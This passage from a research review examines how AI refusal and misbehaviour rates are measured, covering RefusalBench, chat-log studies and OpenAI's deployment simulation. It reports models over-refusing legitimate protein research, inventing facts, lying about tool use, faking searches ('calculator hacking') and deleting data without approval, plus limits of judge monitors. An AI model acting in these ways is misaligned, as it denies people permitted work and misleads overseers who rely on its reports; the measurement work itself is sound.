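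To measure how well a model distinguishes the groups, Weidener and colleagues subtracted its refusal rate in the first column from its rate in the last. Grok 4.20 scored best, at 0.787, although it ranked seventh by overall refusals. Opus 4.7 scored 0.234. This measure counts every refusal in the last column as correct, but those prompts also describe legitimate research that some policies would allow.

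The researchers tested the services through public interfaces, including any filters. Weidener and colleagues think Anthropic's refusals look more like a filter returning a few standard replies than a model reasoning about each case. Testing the models without the filters might have produced fewer refusals. But a biologist refused by a filter still gets no answer, so the product is the right thing to test for this purpose.

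Anthropic, by contrast, reports very low over-refusal for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and describes Opus 5's rate as among the lowest of any recent model. These models are newer than those in RefusalBench, and the claim about Mythos 5 and Fable 5 covers prompts on Anthropic's usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. A model could have a low average on those prompts and still often refuse requests about protein design.

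### Refusals in chat logs

Refusals are much rarer in public chat logs. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined whether refusals explain users' complaints about answers. They took 1,000 random turns, 1,000 that drew a complaint and 1,000 that drew praise from each of LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They then grouped the models' responses by meaning and looked for a group of refusals. Refusals made up about 2.5% of the responses from LMSYS-Chat-1M and less than 1% of those from WildChat. The rates were nearly the same for turns that drew praise and turns that drew complaints.

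These counts are rough. The 2.5% figure is 25 refusals in a sample of 1,000 turns, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. Grouping responses by similarity may miss refusals that look like ordinary answers, such as one that changes the subject. Counting only turns that drew praise or a complaint also leaves out users who left without replying. The responses came from models from 2023 and 2024, and many of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M came from models with little safety training.

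Even a rough estimate of the overall refusal rate puts an upper limit on over-refusal. If r is the overall refusal rate and π is the share of requests that are harmful, then b, the refusal rate on harmless requests, is at most r / (1 − π), its value if every refusal was a mistake. If r is 1% and π is 5%, the model refuses at most 1.05% of harmless requests. WildChat's responses came from versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and an early GPT-3.5 refused 49% of OR-Bench. As a forecast for ordinary users, the benchmark figure would have been too high by a factor of about 47 or more. This comparison is the best evidence for the view, at least for harmless requests and the models of that period.

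The same total doesn't show that the model refused most harmful requests. If every refusal was correct, the model refused a share r / π of the harmful requests and complied with the other 1 − r / π. If some refusals were mistaken, it complied with more. With r at 2.5% and π at 5%, it complied with at least half. This calculation is only an illustration. A moderation tool did flag about 5% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but that figure counts whole conversations, and a flagged message doesn't necessarily break any policy. Still, a low refusal rate in that log could easily reflect models that helped with nearly everything, including harmful requests.

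### Answers to real security questions

Recent models also do well on some real questions about a sensitive subject. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched WildChat for questions about digital security and privacy, a subject on which attackers and their potential victims often ask similar things. Three models voted on which messages were relevant, identifying 14,727. The researchers then chose 270 that asked for advice or information, 30 in each of nine areas such as account management and online harassment.

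The researchers asked each of five models every question ten times. Two models drafted a checklist of what a good answer to each question should include, and two researchers revised it. Three models scored the answers from 1 to 10, because the researchers had found that GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 each gave their own answers the highest marks. An average of 7 or more over the ten attempts counted as good enough. GPT 5.5 reached that level on 98% of the questions, Gemini 3.1 on 94%, Claude Opus 4.7 on 91%, Qwen 3 on 77% and Llama 4 on 47%.

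The study measured the quality of answers and did not count refusals. A needless refusal would fail most of a checklist, so GPT 5.5 probably refused few of these questions without good reason. But some checklists rewarded refusals, such as when someone asked for help with malicious code, and low scores usually came from factual mistakes. For example, Llama 4 once mistook "dox", which means to publish someone's private details, for the antibiotic doxycycline.

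Kim and colleagues also dropped every conversation that WildChat's filter had flagged as toxic, removed messages with known jailbreak openings and kept only English. These steps excluded many of the requests that are hardest to judge, but not all of them. In 31 of 450 messages that the researchers read closely, users sought help with an attack or with getting around a restriction, such as secretly finding out about a contact. The 98% therefore shows that GPT 5.5 handled most ordinary questions on this subject well, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model treats people with bad intentions.

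GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were also tested in RefusalBench, where GPT 5.5 refused 57.9% of the prompts about human proteins and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6%. The studies measured different things, but the contrast is too large for that to be the only explanation. Whether these models seem overcautious depends heavily on the subject.

### Small groups behind a low average

The main objection to this view is that an average over all traffic can hide the few users who could do the most harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on another OpenAI system card, defends the focus on typical performance for most kinds of disallowed content. He does not much mind that a determined user can extract a hateful statement, as long as such statements are rare in practice. That is reasonable for harms that grow with the number of bad answers, but less so for help with a biological weapon, where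 one answer to one capable person could do more harm than thousands of insults.

Rare events also add up on a large service. If 0.056% of turns produced harassing answers, a chatbot that handled 100 million turns a day would give 56,000 such answers in that time before its filters acted. Because rare requests barely affect the overall refusal rate, that rate is almost no guide to how a model handles someone who wants serious help with a weapon. Tests made of hard or extreme prompts exist because ordinary traffic contains so few of these cases, and Williams and colleagues still consider such tests crucial for rare, severe risks.

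People in some legitimate fields have a similar problem. Suppose one request in 10,000 concerns harmless protein design and a model refuses 77% of those. Those refusals add less than 0.01 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, so a company watching only that rate would not notice them, but the biologists would find the product nearly useless.

Refusals do more harm in automated work. Weidener and colleagues point out that when a model runs a chain of research steps, one refusal can stop all of it. If a model refuses each step with probability b, independently of the others, it completes k steps with probability (1 − b)^k. At a refusal rate of 5%, which might be tolerable in a chat, it would finish a ten-step task only about 60% of the time.

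## The view that only replayed conversations can tell

A benchmark score is a model's failure rate on requests that researchers chose, but how often the model misbehaves after release depends on what its users send. People who hold the third view say that nobody can work out one rate from the other by studying the prompts. They say a developer who wants to know how often a model will misbehave in use should take a representative sample of real conversations and see how the model replies.

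A benchmark may not even rank two models correctly. In an invented example, 95% of users' harmful requests are blunt and 5% are veiled. Model A complies with 1% of the blunt requests and 20% of the veiled ones, while model B complies with 3% and 10%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, A would comply with 10.5% of the requests and B with 6.5%, so B would look safer. But A complies with only 1.95% of users' harmful requests, and B with 3.35%.

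Most of the evidence for this view comes from OpenAI, where Williams and colleagues tested a method called deployment simulation. It replays the openings of past conversations to a new model and grades the model's next reply.

### How deployment simulation works

Suppose people are using GPT-5.2 and OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2 and deletes everything that came after each one. One shortened conversation might contain a tenant's questions about a broken boiler, GPT-5.2's answers, and finally a request for a furious letter to the landlord. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply.

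An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has named yet. OpenAI adds any that matter to its list of categories and freezes the judge's instructions for each category, so nobody can later adjust a definition to fit the outcome. The forecast for each category is the share of replies that the judge flags in it.

After release, OpenAI runs the same judge on real conversations with GPT-5.4. It checks whether its list missed any important misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were. In the study's notation, r(X → Y) is the rate when model X replies to openings from model Y's conversations, and r(X) is the rate when people actually use X. The method rests on the approximation

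r(X) ≈ r(X → Y)

This holds if people have much the same conversations with the new model as with the old one, and if the new model behaves the same in the replay as in the product.

OpenAI has used the method to count disallowed content and other misbehaviour, not refusals. Eleven of the study's 20 categories cover content such as harassment, sexual material and help with violent crime. The other nine include inventing facts and lying about tool use. For help with violent crime, the forecast corresponds roughly to π · c from the first section, the share of turns that contain such a request multiplied by the share of those requests the model complies with. A model that refused every message would score perfectly in that category, so the forecasts cannot be used to measure over-refusal.

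A developer could extend the method to refusals. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), says the technique could apply to any property of a deployed model. If a judge labelled every replayed request as harmful or allowed, and every reply as a refusal or compliance, one replay would give estimates of π, c and b. With 100,000 openings and π at 1%, about 1,000 requests would be harmful, enough to estimate c to within about three percentage points.

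### Forecasts for three releases

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They forecast how each of the last three would behave from conversations with the model before it. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts publicly before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones six weeks later. By then people were already using the model, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes.

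They compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's test set of requests that earlier models had handled badly. For disallowed content, 13 rates changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next across the three releases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%). Four examples show how their predictions could differ.

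| Category and releases | Real violations per 100,000 replies | Simulated violations per 100,000 replies | Failures on Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 35.2 → 19.7 | 26.1 → 14.3 | 1.8% → 4.1% |
| Hate, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 38.0 → 17.8 | 37.9 → 27.6 | 15.9% → 2.1% |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 53.0 → 88.7 | 56.2 → 37.8 | 6.6% → 3.9% |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.0% → 0.0% |

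Violent wrongdoing is the best example for this view. GPT-5.1 failed more than twice as often as GPT-5 on the hard prompts, yet violations in real use fell by almost half. For hateful content, both methods predicted the direction of the change correctly, but the improvement on the hard prompts was much larger than in real use. Both methods were wrong about sexual content.

The extremism result may make the gap between the methods look wider than it is. No model failed any of the Challenging Prompts on extremism, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. The three resulting ties counted as errors and make up half of the test's six misses. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, the simulation got 20 right and Challenging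 Prompts 16.

The simulation also predicts actual rates, which a test of hard prompts cannot do on its own. The study measures how far off a forecast is by

error = the larger of (forecast ÷ real rate) and (real rate ÷ forecast)

so if the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both off by a factor of 1.5. That was the median error, according to OpenAI, although the worst errors were far larger. Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of that is easy to achieve. Extremist content is always much rarer than invented facts, so even a forecast that simply repeated the last model's rates would correlate strongly with the new ones.

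### The forecast that nothing will change

Williams and colleagues made that comparison too. They had predicted that the simulation would beat a forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 in every category, but overall it did not.

To score a forecast rate p against K flagged replies out of N, they used

loss = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

which is lower when the forecast makes the outcome less surprising. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. A few common kinds of misbehaviour had a large effect on that average. GPT-5.4 invented facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies, and the simulation had forecast 127, while GPT-5.2's rate was 268. On lying about tools, the simulation forecast 198 and the real rate was 207, far above GPT-5.2's 65.

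For disallowed content, which is closer to harmful compliance, the two forecasts were almost equally accurate. The simulation did better in 7 of the 11 categories, but poor forecasts for harassment and for content that encourages emotional dependence made it slightly less accurate on average. It forecast 36.5 harassing replies per 100,000, while the real rate was 63.4 and GPT-5.2's had been 56.0.

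Williams and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, which favours a forecast of no change. The simulation was closer to the actual rate than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. The first comparison favours the simulation because it includes only categories where a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5, and nobody knows before a release which categories those will be. Still, a developer that assumes no change will never get a warning, so a simulation could be worth running even if its average error is no smaller.

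The simulation did somewhat better against Challenging Prompts. To turn the test's scores into rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category through the results of three earlier models. The simulation had the lower loss in 6 of 9 categories, and the difference in average loss was just statistically significant (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected a mistake in the competing forecasts after seeing the outcomes. A line through three points is also a fragile basis for a forecast. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line predicted 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 11.4.

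### Errors in the replay

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better guess. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the current method.

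To find the cause of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. A faithful replay should reproduce the real rates, apart from chance, so any large gap must come from the simulation itself. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. The researchers estimate that without this problem, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the live product, which they have since fixed.

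The audit step had more success with the same behaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later audited a simulation of that release and found that the audit would have caught it. This is encouraging, but it covers only one new misbehaviour, which was fairly common.

By July 2026 the replay had become more faithful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of 1.2 when GPT-5.5 replied to its own past conversations. But the improvements changed the pipeline so much that OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had already published for GPT-5.5, a step that is supposed to keep OpenAI honest about its forecasts.

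A forecast rate can also depend heavily on the pipeline. OpenAI forecast about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 56 for GPT-5.5 under the older pipeline. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the new pipeline, only the rates for sexual content and responses about mental health differed significantly, so most of the apparent fall in harassment probably comes from the change of pipeline. OpenAI now compares models in the same simulation, which is safer than comparing forecasts from different reports.

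Replays are hardest when a model works with tools. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times, and an untested model could do damage if OpenAI connected it to live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation and a copy of the code. They then showed a judge a real and a simulated run and asked which was real. When the simulating model had this extra information, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when it did not.

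OpenAI used this version for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Across 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval. OpenAI treats these results mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers bring different tasks.

### WildChat as a substitute for private data

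Researchers outside OpenAI can replay WildChat conversations but not ChatGPT's traffic. Williams and colleagues tested how much less accurate their estimates would be if they used WildChat instead. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 random WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in ChatGPT. The mean error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold when they replayed recent ChatGPT conversations. Replaying WildChat also identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

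Replayed conversations give useful but coarse estimates. An outside auditor could probably use them to tell a violation that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 50,000. Choosing between two similar models is much harder. Some errors should cancel when both models reply to the same old conversations, but the comparison was still wrong more than a third of the time.

In their companion post, Sheahan and Carroll report larger errors from a similar experiment. They added two older models, o3 and GPT-5, and used a slightly different list of categories. They attribute the differences from the paper to the extra models.

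| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 | 5 |
| Categories | 20 | 19 |
| Mean error for misbehaviour other than disallowed content | 2.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
| The same, when the judge could not see the model's reasoning | 3.1-fold | 4.0-fold |

The headline figures also measure different things. The paper's 2.44 is a mean error over all categories. The post's headline figure is that 95% of predictions fell within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, or a factor of about 11. That figure describes nearly the worst predictions, so it would be larger than the mean even with identical data.

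The last row of the table matters to outsiders because companies usually keep their models' full reasoning private. A judge may need that reasoning to tell whether a model knowingly invented a fact. OpenAI's judges do not use it for disallowed content, so an outside study of harmful compliance would not need it either.

WildChat predicted some misbehaviour very badly. Sheahan and Carroll single out six categories that depend on tools or long tasks, including calculator hacking and false claims to have finished the work. Errors in these were about 37 times as large as in the others. The errors were probably so large because WildChat contains few long tasks with tools. The 37-fold difference is hard to reconcile with the mean of 3.6 in the table, which covers eight categories, including all six of these. The two figures were presumably averaged differently, since a few very large errors can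 dominate an ordinary mean but affect an average of logarithms much less. All the disallowed-content categories are in the group that WildChat predicted better.

Sheahan and Carroll also tested whether WildChat can reveal differences between models. For each category, they ranked the five models by their rates on WildChat and again by their rates in ChatGPT. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relationship. GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking on the old conversations at about the rate seen in real use, although the models in the original conversations had never done it.

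### Fifteen models and a synthetic audit

Anyone can use WildChat, so researchers can use it to compare models from companies that do not share their traffic. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four laboratories. The laboratories have different rules about what a model may say, so the researchers did not apply OpenAI's categories. Instead, they asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply that showed misaligned behaviour of any kind, and ranked the models by how often it flagged their replies.

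Sheahan and Carroll compared the result with scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations. These run over many turns and are designed to draw out serious misbehaviour such as deception, help with misuse or resistance to human oversight. Eleven models appeared in both sets, although Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some names in the Petri chart from release dates. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order, and their rank correlation was 0.973.

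Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and do not know which is right. A model's behaviour in ordinary conversations may reflect something general about its safety that also affects how it behaves when the stakes are high. If so, replaying everyday chats would be informative even about dangers that seldom arise in them. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may depend largely on common faults, such as making things up, following instructions poorly or refusing the wrong requests. A model with these faults would then do badly on both replayed chats and Petri, and the agreement between them would be weak evidence about serious misbehaviour.

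Models from several laboratories improved over time on both measures, which may be a simpler explanation for the similar rankings. Any two measures that improve steadily will rank old and new models in a similar order. Comparing models released at about the same time would help rule out this explanation. To separate the two explanations that Sheahan and Carroll give, researchers could rank the models again using only Petri's most serious failures.

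The agreement counts against the strictest version of the third view. If models rank in almost the same order on invented conversations as on real ones, a developer that only wants to know which model is safer may not need real conversations. It would still need them to estimate how often users will see a violation.

The judge might also have favoured OpenAI's models, since their training follows similar policies. Sheahan and Carroll raised this problem and repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge. Only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this result is stronger evidence against a quirk of GPT-5.4 than against a preference that both models share.

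### Private data and a shared judge

No outsider can check the main results, because only OpenAI has the conversations. The sample also excludes business accounts, software built on OpenAI's models, conversations with attached files, ChatGPT's Temporary Chats and everyone who has not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who want help with something harmful may be more likely to use a temporary chat or to withhold their data. If so, the forecasts are too low for the whole service, and the check after release cannot reveal the error because it excludes the same conversations.

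The judge raises a similar problem, because GPT-5 labelled both the simulated replies and the real ones. Suppose it recognises only 60% of harassing replies, and that 50 in every 100,000 replies are harassing in both the simulation and real use. The forecast and the measured rate will both be 30, so the method will look perfect although the true rate is 50. The study's forecasts therefore predict only what the judge will flag. This affects comparisons between models less, unless a new model breaks the rules in ways that the judge is worse at spotting.

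False alarms can matter just as much when violations are rare. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would add about 10 cases per 100,000, nearly as many as the total OpenAI measured for non-violent wrongdoing. OpenAI says it validated its judges for earlier safety reports, but that their labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. An independent group could test the judges' accuracy without seeing most of the traffic if OpenAI let it label a random sample of flagged and unflagged replies.

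### One reply at a time

Each replay ends after a single reply. If the new model refuses a request that the old one answered, the replay doesn't show whether the user would have given up, explained the purpose or rephrased the request. The later messages in the log can't show this either, because the user wrote them in response to the old model. OpenAI tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in its estimates. But those estimates covered how often individual replies break the rules, and a developer may also want to know how often a person eventually gets harmful help.

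Users may also bring different requests to a new model, especially if it can do more. For GPT-5.4, this difference mattered less than the errors in the replay. It could matter much more after a large jump in ability, and Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that the method would work in that case. Even while the same model was in use, rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this variation. The researchers suggest sampling only the most recent conversations in future.

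### Events too rare to appear

A replay may find no violations at all in some category. This does not mean that the rate is zero. If each reply breaks a rule with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no violations in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

With no violations in 100,000 conversations, the bound is 3/100,000, so the true rate could be as high as about one in 33,000. Lowering the bound to one in 10 million would take 30 million conversations with no violations.

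The calculation assumes that the judge catches every violation. If it catches half, the bound doubles. Misbehaviour that nobody has defined is even harder to find. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new type only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new types. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out only new types more common than about 0.003%, which is nearly seven times 3/n.

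A very low bound is weak evidence that the model refuses the most dangerous requests, because those requests are so rare. Suppose one turn in a million asks for serious help with a biological weapon. A sample of 100,000 turns has only about a 10% chance of containing such a request, so a model that complied every time would usually pass with no violations. The replay bounds only the product π · c, so when π is this small, c could have any value from 0 to 1.

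Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. If a filter marked 1% of conversations as sensitive, a developer could take half its sample from that group and calculate

overall rate = 0.01 · r(sensitive) + 0.99 · r(other)

With 100,000 conversations in total, the sensitive half would contain 50 times as many of these conversations as a random sample would. The result would depend heavily on the filter, because any dangerous request it missed would be as hard to find as before. Sampling cannot find requests that people have not yet thought to make, such as those that only a more capable model could fulfil. OpenAI therefore presents deployment simulation as a complement to deliberate attacks on its models and targeted tests of rare dangers, and still uses all three.

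## Whether wording or the kind of request moves the refusal rate

A model may refuse a larger share of a benchmark than of a chat log because the benchmark contains more dangerous requests, or because it contains the same requests worded in ways the model is more likely to refuse. Critics of benchmark wording rely on the second explanation. Testing it requires knowing roughly how people phrase sensitive requests and how much refusal rates differ between kinds of request.

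### How people phrase sensitive requests

Kim and colleagues closely read 450 WildChat messages about security and privacy. In 31 of them (6.9%), the user sought help with an attack or with getting around a restriction. Nine of these targeted a person, nine a computer system and six a platform's rules. Others looked professional or educational but asked for something an attacker could use. In one, the user told the model to act as a security consultant and list ways of exploiting a web browser.

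The 6.9% comes from a sample that doesn't represent all traffic, because Kim and colleagues dropped the conversations flagged as toxic and then took 50 messages from each of nine topics, however common the topic was. If 6.9% of all 14,727 messages they identified on the subject sought this sort of help, that would be about 1,000 messages, or 0.06% of the 1.7 million they searched.

The quoted examples are mostly short and plain. One user wanted to open a private browsing window that their organisation had disabled. Another wanted to gather information about a contact "without them knowing", a phrase close to the "without getting caught" that critics of AdvBench consider unrealistic. A handful of examples can't show how common such phrases are, but some people do state a dubious purpose openly.

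Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2025), in *Show or Tell?*, studied the wording of requests in general. They divided 211,414 opening messages from WildChat into four parts: the request itself, any supporting context (such as a pasted article), any role the model should play, and the remaining words that frame the request, such as "Can you help me to". They did the same for requests that Wikipedia editors and users of Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, made to one another. WildChat users spent a smaller share of their words on framing, and their framing was less varied. Many just gave a command, such as "Write an article about jogging." The difference remained when the researchers excluded these bare commands.

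People often give chatbots orders, so the imperatives in AdvBench are less unnatural than they may seem. But many natural requests also include context, which AdvBench's short commands lack. Zhu and colleagues separately examined 2,092 people who had used the service for more than two weeks and started at least ten conversations. Their first requests were mostly one or two bare commands, but by the twentieth they more often combined a request with context. A log of experienced users may therefore contain different wording from a log of newcomers, even if both groups want the same things. The researchers did not analyze harmful requests separately, and those may follow a different pattern.

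Requests for stories can be much longer. Deshmukh and colleagues found a median of 114 words, with the middle half between 53 and 309. They dropped all messages under 20 words, so the true median is probably lower. Most of these prompts gave instructions and a premise. Explicit prompts, which contained sexual, fetish or body-humour content, made up 43.5%.

Two early studies compared real harmful prompts with curated ones. One of them, *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), labelled 10,166 messages that people sent to the chatbot Vicuna in spring 2023 and judged 7.1% of them toxic. OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 11.7% of the toxic messages. A small model trained on six older datasets caught 37%, and the same model trained on ToxicChat caught 69%. Lin and colleagues think the older data worked less well because people on social media state their views directly, whereas chatbot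 users ask questions or give instructions that can seem friendly. However, the study measured how well software detects toxic messages, not how often chatbots refuse them. Most of the older datasets also contained no requests to a chatbot, so they are a poor substitute for AdvBench.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) found an average of about six tactics for getting past a model's safeguards in real user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, compared with about two in prompts from three curated safety-training datasets. However, the researchers kept a real prompt only if a lightly safety-trained model gave it a harmful answer. This removed blunt requests that even such a model would refuse, so the comparison is weak evidence of how people usually word harmful requests.

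### Refusal rates for different kinds of request

Deshmukh and colleagues used WildGuard, a classifier that detects refusals, to label the replies to story prompts. Models refused about 23% of the explicit prompts and 1.9% of the others. The overall refusal rate for stories therefore depends heavily on how many are explicit. With 43.5% explicit, it is

0.435 × 23% + 0.565 × 1.9% = 11.1%

If only 8.5% were explicit, which is the share in WildChat as a whole, the same two rates would give 3.7%. The overall rate would fall by two thirds with no change in the models or in how anyone worded a request. (An explicit story may or may not break a developer's rules, so the 23% probably includes some over-refusals.)

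The kind of request also matters among harmful prompts. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, and had GPT-5.5 label every reply. The noncompliance rate was 95% for requests about violent crimes, 92% for those about sex-related crimes, and only 47% for specialised advice, a category that includes medical and legal questions.

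The same models answered the prompts in every category and the same judge assessed the responses, so the 48-point range must come mainly from the prompts. But Li and colleagues began with only ten prompts per category before adding 60 more overall, and a few unusual prompts could noticeably change a category's rate. The study also does not isolate the effect of wording. It took 132 prompts from SORRY-Bench and 68 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, but the researchers preferred SORRY-Bench prompts when they filled the categories and then drew the extra prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Comparing the two sources would therefore mix differences in topic with differences in wording.

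Topic can affect refusals of harmless prompts too. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in a dataset about demographic groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to answer a message in which someone said they were proud to be Jewish.

A cautious model can still refuse few ordinary requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open-weight model with a relatively low compliance rate on harmless requests related to safety topics. But on 100,000 English prompts from the filtered version of WildChat, Beam refused 2.3%, compared with 2.7% for Nemotron 3 Ultra and 4.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Its caution had little effect on this average because most of the prompts didn't involve sensitive topics.

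Refusal rates can differ widely even between two samples from the same log. Kireyev drew two samples of WildChat conversations with the same version of GPT-4o from roughly the same months. One was general traffic, and the other included only conversations whose first message scored above a low cutoff on OpenAI's moderation tool. GPT-4o refused in 4.2% of its turns in the general sample and 10.4% in the sensitive one. People wrote the messages in both samples for their own purposes, so selecting more sensitive messages was enough to make the refusal rate about 2.5 times as high.

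### Separating the mix of requests from everything else

A researcher can estimate how much of a gap in refusal rates comes from the mix of requests by calculating what the benchmark's refusal rate would be if it had the log's mix. In the invented example below, every request is harmful under the policy and concerns either violence or fraud.

| | Violence | Fraud | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
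| Share of the benchmark | 50% | 50% | |
| Refusal rate on the benchmark | 98% | 90% | 94% |
| Share of the log | 10% | 90% | |
| Refusal rate in the log | 90% | 60% | 63% |

The model refuses 94% of the benchmark and 63% of the log, a gap of 31 percentage points. With the log's mix, the benchmark's rate would be

0.1 × 98% + 0.9 × 90% = 90.8%

The mix therefore accounts for 94 − 90.8 = 3.2 points of the gap. The other 27.8 points come from differences within the two kinds, because the model refuses violence and fraud less often in the log than on the benchmark. In general, if w is the share of a set that belongs to one kind of request and r is the refusal rate for that kind,

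gap = Σ (w(benchmark) − w(log)) · r(benchmark) + Σ w(log) · (r(benchmark) − r(log))

where each sum runs over all the kinds. The first sum is the part due to the mix, and the second is the remainder.

The answer depends on which set the researcher adjusts. If the log had the benchmark's even mix, its refusal rate would be 75%, so the mix would account for 12 points of the gap and 19 would remain. The mix has a larger effect when the researcher adjusts the log because the two kinds' refusal rates differ more there (90% and 60%) than on the benchmark (98% and 90%). Both calculations are valid, so a study should report both figures or explain its choice.

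*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* uses the same technique to compare refusals across demographic groups. Some groups appear more often in toxic prompts, which models refuse more, so a group's raw refusal rate partly reflects the prompts that mention it. To correct for this, the researchers calculated

adjusted rate = Σ (refusal rate for the group on prompts of type t) · (share of type t in the whole benchmark)

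where t is either harmless or toxic. The correction changed some rates by as much as 1.16 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 points for Teuken. These changes are small, but the method could make a much larger difference between a benchmark and a log, whose mixes are likely to differ more.

Applying it to a log requires sorting the requests by kind, which is difficult to automate. A moderation tool that misses most toxic messages, as OpenAI's did in ToxicChat, would put many harmful requests in the wrong group. Expert labels would be more reliable, but harmful requests are rare, so experts would have to read many messages to find enough.

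### Severity, detail and earlier turns

Differences in severity, rather than wording, could explain some or all of the 27.8 points left over in the example, because two requests can both concern fraud and still differ in how much harm they could do. Suppose that all the benchmark's fraud requests concern large thefts, while two thirds of the log's concern minor matters such as padding an expense claim. If the model refuses 90% of the serious requests and 45% of the minor ones in both sets, it refuses 90% of the benchmark's fraud requests and 60% of the log's, and the whole 30-point difference within fraud comes from severity.

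Finer categories would reduce this problem but not remove it. In a sample containing only sensitive messages, Kireyev found that a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo refused about 16% of turns overall, but 42% of messages in the highest tenth of moderation scores. A single "sensitive" category would have hidden this difference.

Natural requests may also contain more detail, which is hard to separate from meaning. In the first section's invented message about secretly tracking a boyfriend's phone, the user says that the phone is his and that they know the PIN. These details make the message sound more natural, but they also show whose phone it is and how easily the user could install an app. If a model responds differently to this message than to a one-line version, the cause may be the added facts rather than the style. People may also state an innocent purpose, which a later section covers.

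Earlier turns in a conversation can also affect refusals. A benchmark prompt is usually sent alone, while a logged request may follow several messages that explain it. Kim and colleagues checked 171 security and privacy messages from 100 conversations and found that only 10 (5.8%) depended on the rest of the conversation. A line from a long role-play, however, might not make sense alone. The test of Beam avoided this problem by using only single-turn conversations, so its results may not hold for longer ones.

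### An experiment that would isolate wording

To measure the effect of wording, researchers would need pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words. They could take several hundred sensitive requests from a log and write a benchmark-style version of each, with the same aim, severity and facts. Several people who did not know what the study was testing would compare the versions, and the researchers would discard any pair whose two versions seemed to ask for different help. The pairs should include requests that the policy allows as well as ones it forbids, because a change in wording might reduce harmful compliance and increase over-refusal at the same time.

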